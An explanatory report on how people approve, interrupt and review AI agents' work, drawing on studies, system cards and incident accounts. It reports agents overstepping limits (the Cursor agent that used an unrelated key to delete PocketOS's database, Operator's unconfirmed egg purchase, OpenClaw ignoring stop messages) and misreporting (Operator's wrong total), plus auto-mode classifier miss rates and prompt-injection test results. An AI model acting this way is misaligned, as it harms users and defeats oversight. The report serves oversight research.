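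The most precise controls are in tools for programmers, who know what a file path or a command is. Yet 56% of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions wanted finer controls, and about half said they set constraints in advance. A person booking a trip through ChatGPT's agent mode had no comparable settings, although the agent could open their Gmail. In an organisation, administrators can set limits that individual users can't, such as the peer review that Amazon now requires.

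Yan's user study tested whether people without a software background would use simpler controls. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Thirty-five of them first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. This group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in a group that decided on each action separately. Yan added participants to the rule-setting group partway through the study, but the original randomly assigned participants showed a similar gap.

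The "never" rules automatically stopped all 31 excessive actions they covered, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules and "ask" for 114. All the private information in the simulation was irrelevant to the task, so banning access to it would not have hindered the task, yet only 10 of the 35 participants did so. They had to choose before they knew what the agent would try to do, and no real money or data was at risk. By choosing "ask", they put off most of the decisions until the agent requested permission for a particular action.

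## Approving a plan or a single action before it runs

In plan approval, the user reads, edits and accepts an agent's proposed list of steps before any of them runs. In action confirmation, the agent stops before a particular action and asks the user for permission. For the Lisbon trip, a plan might be "find newsletters older than six months, delete them, compare flights, book the cheapest, reserve a hotel near the conference". A confirmation would appear later, when the agent is about to pay a €310 fare.

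| | Plan approval | Action confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The intended steps in order, without details the agent has yet to find | One action with its details, such as the airline, dates and price |
| How often the system asks | Usually once per task, and again if the plan changes | Anything from never to hundreds of times per task |
| Errors the user can catch | A misread goal, a missing or unwanted step, a poor method | A wrong date, recipient, file or amount |
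| Errors the user will probably miss | Mistakes that depend on what the agent finds later | A poor approach in which each step looks reasonable |

A user who sees "six months" in the plan can change it to a year before the agent selects any messages. But the user can't tell from the plan that the selection will include 30 receipts, because the agent hasn't searched the inbox yet. A user who reads the payment request can see that the flight is in the wrong week, but not that the agent never checked the airline where they have air miles.

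### How a plan editor works

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its lead component, the Orchestrator, draws up a plan and assigns the steps to more specialised agents or to the user. A task goes through these stages:

1. Propose. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question. It then writes a plan, and can search the web or consult saved plans to do so. Each step has a title, some details in ordinary language and the name of the agent that will carry it out.
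2. Edit. The user can change the steps directly, type a comment or ask for a new plan. The Orchestrator then produces an updated version for the user to review, and the two can repeat this as often as necessary.
3. Accept. Nothing runs until the user presses a button or types "accept".
4. Run. Before it gives each instruction, the Orchestrator checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works.
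5. Re-plan. If a step fails, for example because a website is unreachable, the Orchestrator drafts a new plan and needs the user's permission to start it.

More users can check a plan written in ordinary language than one written as a computer program, but a program could cover many more situations. For example, the step "book the cheapest flight" is easy to read but doesn't specify whether the price should include a suitcase.

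Mozannar and colleagues expect editing a plan to save users at least as much time as it takes. A misunderstanding is easier to correct before an agent has worked for an hour than afterwards. Users also know things that they didn't put in the request. In one example, someone wants a charger for a Surface laptop and knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. The request doesn't mention this, so an agent could reasonably plan to look on Amazon, and the user can correct that plan in seconds. Mozannar and colleagues also expect users to watch the work less closely once they have approved a plan, which is only safe if the agent keeps to it.

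The team tested the prototype with simulated users on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, the system completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan. The test can't show how much of the gain came from editing plans, because the simulated user could also help during the work and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

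Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) built *AgentClick*, a similar editor for agents that run in a terminal, a text-only window where plans scroll past among logs and other output. In one demonstration, Claude Code planned how to train an image-recognition model. In the terminal, Claude Code asked which software framework to use without showing the steps that would follow. AgentClick showed each step in a web browser as a card that the user could edit, reorder or remove. The user added instructions to save the model at regular intervals and to keep the graphics processor busy, and the agent followed both. The user could have typed the same instructions in the terminal, but would have had to think of them before seeing the steps.

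Zhuang and colleagues present only demonstrations, so it remains unknown whether the cards help people catch more mistakes. AgentClick works without changes to the agent's code. The agent learns from written instructions when to submit something for review, so the review, like a written prohibition, depends on the agent following the instructions and is not enforced.

Commercial coding agents also offer plan approval. Claude Code can present a plan and wait for a decision, and users reject 39% of these plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate shows that users often don't accept plans automatically. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user found a mistake, because people also reject reasonable plans when they prefer a different one.

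### Feeling trapped after the first prompt

Many agents start work as soon as they receive a prompt. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) studied how people new to agents cope with this. They reviewed 102 products that companies market as AI agents and sorted the advertised uses into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides or websites, and doing research or giving recommendations. They then chose one task from each group: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

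Thirty-one people each attempted two tasks with Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent. Most of them often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. They had 20 minutes for each task, described their thoughts as they worked, and gave an interview afterwards. Participants generally completed the tasks and were impressed with the agents, although the team had chosen tasks it knew were feasible.

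Writing the first prompt caused much of the difficulty. Some participants meant to guide the agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task, and the participants felt trapped. Others wrote very detailed prompts to keep the agent from going astray. When the first result was poor, several thought it would be faster to start again than to ask for changes.

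Shome and colleagues conclude that users should be able to review and edit a plan before the agent starts, and to pause the work or go back later. This is reasonable given what they saw, but they did not test it, because the study included no agent with a plan editor. Manus usually outlined its steps, which suggests that showing users a plan helps little if they can't change it before the work begins.

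Some choices are hard to settle in a plan. Many participants wanted to pick their own flights because their preferences about air miles, stops and departure times depended on one another and were hard to put into words. In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator can assign steps to the user as well as to agents, so a plan can leave the choice of flight to the user.

### How a confirmation gate works

An approved plan still leaves many details open, so an agent may also need to stop before particular actions. A confirmation gate handles this in four steps:

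1. Classify the action. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or submit an order, so a language model judges each click. Users can also choose to approve every action.
2. Show the action. The user needs its exact details and likely effects, such as "pay €310 to this airline for a non-refundable ticket, 12 to 15 May".
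3. Wait. The software holds the action until the user answers. If the fare rises in the meantime, the earlier request is out of date and the software should ask again.
4. Proceed or refuse. If the user approves, the software carries out that action and no other. If the user refuses, the agent can look for another way to reach the goal, unless the user has ruled out the goal as well.

Permission requests often leave out details the user needs. In an example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes the agent's risks and safeguards, a user asks Operator to delete all emails under a Gmail label. Operator replies that it has selected the emails and asks whether to delete them, but doesn't say how many there are or whether the user could recover them. For the 1,140 newsletters, the user would also want to see the senders and the messages the agent was least sure about. Salerno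 and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether the user can undo the action, and how.

An approval request can also offer more choices than yes and no. In AgentClick, the user can rewrite one paragraph of an email before the agent sends it, or approve only some of the changes to a file. If the only choices were yes and no, a user who disliked one sentence would have to accept it or reject the whole email and explain the problem.

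### The eggs that Operator bought

A confirmation can protect the user only if it appears, and none appeared before the egg purchase mentioned earlier. In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his column, republished by the NZ Herald, he then logged Operator in to his grocery delivery services without thinking about the payment cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but Operator went to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer.

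A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator wrongly reported the total as $19.68.

OpenAI's policy required Operator to get confirmation before any purchase, and the company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake. But OpenAI relied on training the model to ask, so a request appeared only if the model produced one. In OpenAI's pre-release tests on 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. Operator also had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on certain sensitive sites when the user looked away, but this evidently did not apply on Instacart.

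Confirmations were still useful. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance when OpenAI gave it 100 typical prompts without these safeguards. Five of them were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. However, the 92% figure measures only how often the model asked for confirmation, not how often users then noticed a mistake.

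Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, did better on purchases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases that required it, including every financial transaction. OpenAI thinks flaws in the test made the overall figure too low. The agent still asked only because OpenAI had trained it to. Software that blocked every payment until the user clicked "approve" would not depend on the model's behaviour, but it would have to identify which actions were payments.

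Plan approval alone might not have prevented the purchase in Fowler's case. A sensible plan for his request would have been to search several shops, compare prices and report back, and he would have had no reason to reject it. Approving that plan would have prevented the purchase only if software had then checked each action against the plan and held any that weren't in it.

### How people answer permission requests

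When requests do appear, users may not read them. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle requests from agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and 107 survey respondents answered these questions.

About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose several answers, and 32% said they look mainly at the file the request names, while 25% said they look mainly at the command or title. Many said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain greater privileges (77%) or when they didn't expect the request (64%).

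Their willingness to approve also depends on the action. Almost all (98%) were more comfortable with read-only access than with other permissions, and 82% were more likely to approve when the agent was working in an isolated environment. About 69% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67% were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. About 62% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let an agent run commands with full administrator rights.

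These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful the respondents were. Even so, a third admitted becoming less careful over time. One interviewee said he was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests were so similar. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones.

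Users rarely refuse permission requests, according to developers' own data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and by August 2026 Anthropic reported that the figure was 97%. About 62% of users have also at some point skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

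If 97% of requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97% of them, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

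Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click through requests quickly may also see more of them. Fatigue can't be the main reason so few refused, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, and some may not have understood the command. People protecting their own work may do better. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

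### Automatic approval classifiers

Anthropic calls this check auto mode. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless users or administrators had already chosen another setting. The software immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits within the project folder, which programmers can usually review and reverse. A classifier, a language model instructed to look for danger, judges most other actions, including shell commands.

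The classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information more carefully to avoid blocking harmless actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read, so neither the agent's explanations nor instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page can persuade it to approve an action.

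When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user. Unlike a gate that requires the user's approval for every risky action, auto mode can block one without telling the user.

At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the attempt. The table shows how often the classifier made mistakes when Anthropic first tested it.

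| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most unnecessary blocks but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

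In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Salerno and colleagues warn of a related mistake in systems that learn from users' past decisions. Someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the system to make the same choice for them in future.

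Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and the share of artificial attack examples it missed then fell from 12% to 7% in tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had stopped.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

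OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt injection attacks, with ten attempts at each. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when permission checks were off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The Codex results are better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help, although OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

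### When approval becomes a formality

The tester study supports a serious objection to approvals. If people accept almost everything, the requests slow the work down without making it much safer, and they shift the blame to a user who has technically agreed. The usual reply is that people will pay attention if requests are less frequent and better presented.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful (an invented figure). A gate that requires approval for every action would produce 1,000 requests, 995 of them for harmless actions. If the gate required approval only for actions flagged by a classifier with the error rates from Anthropic's first test, it would produce about eight requests, roughly four of them for harmful actions. The user would have a good reason to read each request, but about one harmful action would run without approval.

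Whether this is an improvement depends on the user. Someone who refuses only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did, would stop fewer than one of the five if they had to approve every action. With the classifier, they would stop as many by refusing about 16% of the harmful actions they saw. A careful user who would have refused 90% is worse off, because the classifier lets 17% of harmful actions run without their review. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

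Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when they see fewer requests and more of them are bad. In Yan's simulated day, participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, perhaps because there were only 18 actions and 7 were excessive. But the actions were also easier to understand than shell commands, and the participants had different backgrounds from Anthropic's testers, so the number of requests may not explain the difference. The 39% rejection rate for plans is similar evidence, but plans also differ from permission requests in content as well as frequency.

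Asking less often is probably not enough. The testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands even before they had seen many requests, so asking them only once might have done little better. They also needed to understand what each command would do. A plain description next to the command, such as "this permanently deletes the customer database", should help with that. The survey respondents said they read risky requests more carefully, but they can do that only if they recognise the risk. None of these studies compared different ways of presenting the same request, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

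The timing of approval requests matters too. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. If users confirm only at the end, an early mistake may already have ruined the later steps, and they may have to start again.

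## Pausing, redirecting and stopping a system while it works

The agent decides when to ask for approval, but the user decides when to interrupt, usually because something looks wrong or they have changed their mind. A product may offer only one stop button, although the user may want any of four things. Suspending pauses the work and keeps its state so that the agent can continue later. Redirecting adds an instruction while the work continues. Cancelling drops the remaining steps but leaves the agent available for other work, and terminating ends the program itself.

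Suppose the assistant has bought the flight to Lisbon and is reserving the hotel when the user interrupts.

| Interruption | The hotel reservation in progress | The flight already bought |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Goes through if the hotel already has the request, otherwise waits | Stays bought, and any deadline for free changes keeps running |
| Redirect | Usually finishes before the agent reads the new instruction | Stays bought, even if the new instruction makes it useless |
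| Cancel | May finish or break off, depending on the software | Stays bought, so the user may have a ticket and no room |
| Terminate | Breaks off on the user's computer, but the hotel may still process it | Stays bought, and the agent may lose its record of the purchase |

A pause is cleanest between two steps, when no tool is running. According to OpenAI, Codex pauses this way when it needs approval and waits for the user to answer. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system for generating safety tests, a paused agent may inspect the work, hold or cancel queued operations, save its state, report, and ask for permission to resume. The agent fails the test if it runs one more queued operation before stopping, or acknowledges the pause and keeps calling tools.

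By default, OpenClaw, the software behind the inbox deletions mentioned earlier, uses a message sent during a task to redirect the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the message reaches the model only after the current tool calls finish. If the agent can't accept it then, the message waits until the run ends. Agents also have trouble using new instructions after receiving them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew part of the request midway. The updates generally improved success, but unevenly, and even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. Some agents would have needed to reverse earlier steps as well as change later ones.

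Cancelling is difficult because the work may be in several places. OpenClaw's general stop command cancels waiting messages before it aborts the active run, because one of them could otherwise start a new run in a half-stopped session. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that output and unfinished work from an aborted request to the model's server can still affect the application. Their system, built at Nvidia, first revokes the old run's permission to publish anything and then winds it down. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, the system published no obsolete output. It can't recall a payment request that an airline has already received.

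Terminating the program also doesn't undo what it has already done. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping it would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

### The time condition

An interruption can prevent an action only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the control < time left before the commit point

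The control also takes time to work. For example, OpenClaw waits for a tool call to finish. That delay belongs on the left side too.

If a task has many commit points, the user may be able to stop it before all the damage is done. Suppose an agent deletes five newsletters a second. The user takes 60 seconds to notice that receipts are disappearing, 10 to decide and 20 to find the stop button. By then the agent has deleted 450 of the 1,140 messages, and stopping it saves the other 690. If the agent instead sends a single request to delete all 1,140, the user is too late to save any. Designers can shorten the time the user needs by adding alerts and a stop button on the user's phone, or give the user more time by delaying the action.

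### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was working in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found a different access key in an unrelated file and used it to tell Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete the storage volume that held the database and its backups.

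In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, reports that the deletion took a single request, with no confirmation step. Once Railway had accepted the request, stopping the agent would not have saved the data. To stop it in time, someone watching the screen would have had to recognise within seconds that a command issued during test work was aimed at live data. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but was far too slow to prevent the deletion.

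Railway eventually recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware, although early reports suggested that it was lost for good. In the meantime, Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that Railway's recovery took about an hour and used disaster backups that the company kept separately.

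*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains why there was no time to intervene. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could undo the deletion until then. Deletion requests sent by software, like the agent's, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to those requests too. With that delay, Crane would still have had almost two days to undo the deletion after the ten minutes had passed.

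A more limited key would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to stop the agent. Crane says Railway's keys all had full authority. Abdelwahab says more limited ones existed, but concedes the website didn't make it obvious which to choose.

### Stop messages that didn't stop OpenClaw

Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, had more time to intervene but still couldn't use it. In February 2026, after weeks of successful trials on a test inbox, she asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to delete or archive in her real one and wait for her approval. The real inbox was much larger. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room and lost the instruction to wait. The agent then began clearing the inbox.

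Yue's stop messages had no effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She ran to the Mac mini running the agent and ended every process there. Under the time condition, she had noticed and decided soon enough, but she had to go to another room to reach a control that worked.

OpenClaw's code suggests why typed messages can fail to stop it. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software once recognised only "/stop" and six single words, including "stop", "abort" and "wait", as stop commands. Any other message went to the model as ordinary conversation, and even an added exclamation mark could prevent a match. The change added phrases such as "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". If Yue was using a version with the short list, a longer plea would have reached the model as a redirection it could ignore instead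 of cancelling the task.

The current list is longer and covers several languages, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, but it no longer includes "wait". Users also need a separate instruction to end commands that the agent has started in the background. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a stricter system, in which a few exact words beginning with an exclamation mark trigger fixed actions, such as restarting a stuck session. This works reliably for users who remember the words, but a visible button is easier to use in a panic.

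Crane describes a similar failure in Cursor in December 2025. When a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the incident to a critical bug in how the software enforced its planning mode.

Wang and colleagues may overstate how many emails Yue permanently lost. In the messages she shared, the agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds. Archived emails still exist, and mail services usually keep trashed ones for a while, so she may have been able to recover some. However, the agent's description of its own actions is weak evidence.

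### The study of 695 incidents

PocketOS and OpenClaw are both in the collection that Canwen Wang, Qing Xiao, Haiyi Zhu and Hong Shen of Carnegie Mellon University built to find out how interactions between people and agents go wrong. They started with every record in two public databases of publicly reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. As of 17 June 2026, the AIAAIC Repository had 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database had 1,505, for a total of 3,754.

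To find candidates, the team searched for 98 agent products by name, took every record tagged "agentic", and looked for "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its news reports and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not involve a deployed agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the failure did not arise between the agent and the people dealing with it.

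They screened a random sample of 280 records that the search had not selected, and 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents. All 23 fit the existing categories, so the list of failure types is probably more complete than the collection of incidents.

To derive the categories, two authors described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 failure modes. They then coded 139 incidents independently to measure their agreement and divided the remaining 556 between them. Four of the failure modes concern a user's power to limit, stop or reverse an agent's actions.

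| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| No timely intervention | The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it before it took effect | 60 | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and it didn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
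| No effective repair | The people affected could not undo, correct or otherwise remedy the result | 42 | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was between 0.74 and 0.93 for each of the 12 failure modes, and 0.95 for the level of autonomy. These figures are high, but they measure only how similarly the two coders read the reports, and both could have been misled by a report that was wrong or out of date. An incident can have several failure modes, so the rows do not add up to the number of incidents.

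PocketOS is an example of "no timely intervention", while Yue's inbox is an example of a failed intervention. A better stop button might have helped Yue but could not have helped Crane. In the low-autonomy cases, the problem was often a conversation that the user could not stop. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected them.

Calculating how often agents leave people no time to intervene would require the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, which neither database has. The 60 such incidents among the 695 therefore don't give a rate for agent use in general. The incidents are also unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues warn that public records may favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that they rarely include failures that companies caught internally. A user who stops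 an agent in time usually has nothing to report, so the collection leaves out most successful interruptions and can't show how often stopping an agent works.

High-autonomy incidents make up 35% of the collection but 90% of the "no timely intervention" category, a difference that needs similarly careful interpretation. It is consistent with agents that work alone leaving people less time to react, but the study defines high autonomy as working alone, so part of the connection follows from the definition. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly from later years, when the products were different. A direct test of the time condition would need the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, which the databases don't record. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the size of the counts.

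### Do experienced users supervise, or just trust?

Data from ordinary use can show how often people interrupt an agent, including when nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

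Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let it work and step in when it goes wrong. If they had only come to trust it more, they might interrupt less.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. Users who turn off approvals can no longer refuse an action when the agent asks, so some former refusals become interruptions even if these users are no more watchful. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic mentions this possibility and adds that new users approve actions partly because that was the product's default. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within about five months of signing up is also an unusually heavy user, and may have worked differently from the start.

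Users' reasons for interrupting an agent give some support to the idea that they are supervising it, though mostly for the quality of its work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements. In 14%, the user had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of these common reasons is specifically about preventing a dangerous action.

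A user would often have to react quickly to interrupt a turn, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Very long turns instead require the user to stay attentive for a long time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) said they kept monitoring agents after handing over a task and stepped in mainly when an agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. They wanted agents to check in at similar points. For example, 66% of those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. These habits are self-reported, and other developers say they rarely watch an agent live.

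Trust and supervision probably both increase, but the evidence for trust is stronger. Turning off approvals is a direct sign of trust, whereas the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could have several causes. A high rate of interruptions within automatically approved sessions would be better evidence of supervision, especially if the interruptions came before harmful actions took effect. Users may not catch many of those actions, though. Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands when the software stopped and asked them, and a command that scrolls past without a question is easier to miss.

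Most new users also no longer choose automatic approval in the same way as the users in these figures, because auto mode is now Claude Code's usual default. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Future increases in automatic approval will therefore be weaker evidence of trust.

*SWE-chat*, a study from outside Anthropic, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3%. Anthropic had found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. The two studies may have counted questions differently or looked at different kinds of users. Users in *SWE-chat* mainly controlled the agent by waiting for it to finish and then telling it what to correct, which they did after roughly 46% of prompts.

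## Reviewing and revising finished work

A user who checks an agent's work only after it is finished can still catch a mistake before it takes effect if the work is a draft. If the work has already taken effect, the user can only try to repair the mistake, for example by asking an airline to change a paid booking.

### Staging areas

A staging area holds finished work before the commit point. Programmers have an especially good one in the branch, a separate version of the code where an agent can make changes while customers keep using the main version. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Colleagues can read the changes, run the program and ask for another attempt, and the main version stays the same until someone merges the branch.

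Email drafts and shopping baskets do the same job for other tasks. A basket is less dependable than a draft, because the €310 fare in it may rise or sell out while the user is checking the dates.

Many everyday actions have no staging area. A phone call to a hotel, an instant bank transfer and a command to unlock the front door all take effect as the agent performs them. Developers can add a stage to some actions, for example by having the agent type a chat message but letting the user send it. An agent could also show the user a script before it phones the hotel, but it can't know in advance what the receptionist will ask. In some tasks, the agent has to act before it can finish the work the user would review. For example, if a conference hotel gives a discount only to people with a registration number, the agent has to register the user before it can show them the final price.

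A staging area protects the user only if all the effects of the work stay inside it. An agent preparing a draft itinerary may write to a colleague to check a date before the user reviews the draft. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was working in a test environment, and even a careful review of its finished code would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

### What a reviewer needs

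A reviewer first needs a comparison of how things stood before and after the agent acted. Programmers use a "diff", which marks the lines a change adds and removes. For the inbox, a comparison could list the 1,140 missing messages by sender. But a comparison shows changes only in the places it covers, so one that covered the inbox alone would not show that the agent had also changed the user's mail-forwarding settings.

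Claims need evidence that the reviewer can check. If the agent reports that it booked the cheapest flight, the user needs the fares it compared and the time it looked them up. A written report needs a link from each claim to the passage that supports it.

The reviewer also needs a record of what the agent did and where it departed from the request, such as "booked 13 May because the flights on 12 May were full". The software that carried out the actions is a better source than the agent's summary. Operator, for instance, told its user the wrong total for the eggs.

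Finally, the reviewer should be able to accept one change and reject another. A user could then keep the 30 receipts and delete the other 1,110 messages. This is easy because the deletions are independent. But rejecting the flight and accepting the hotel could leave the user with a room on the wrong nights. Code changes can also rely on each other, so a programmer who accepts only some of them needs to test the result. An agent can help by grouping changes that depend on one another.

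### Tracing decisions back to the evidence

After a long task, the evidence a reviewer needs may be scattered across hundreds of messages, files and tool results. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a system to find the decisions that a user should check, along with the evidence for them. It works in four steps:

1. Collect. Ordinary software splits the code or the record of the session into small pieces and notes where each one came from.
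2. Group. The software puts pieces from the same activity together. For a session, a group contains what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it replied.
3. Connect. The software sorts related groups by task and links them, which produces a map of the work called an evidence-grounded behavior graph.
4. Judge. A language model compares parts of the map with the user's requirements, names the decisions the user should check and cites the evidence.

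The first three steps use no language model, so the system can't invent evidence while building the map. It can still leave out relevant parts when it selects what to show.

Sun and colleagues added the system to Codex as three reviews. Before Codex carries out a plan, it checks whether the plan leaves an important choice open. Before it reports back, it checks whether it has departed from the plan and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. A failed tool call is enough to trigger the check for departures, and ten tool calls or five minutes of work are enough for the check on conclusions. Codex has to inspect the evidence before it can record an assessment.

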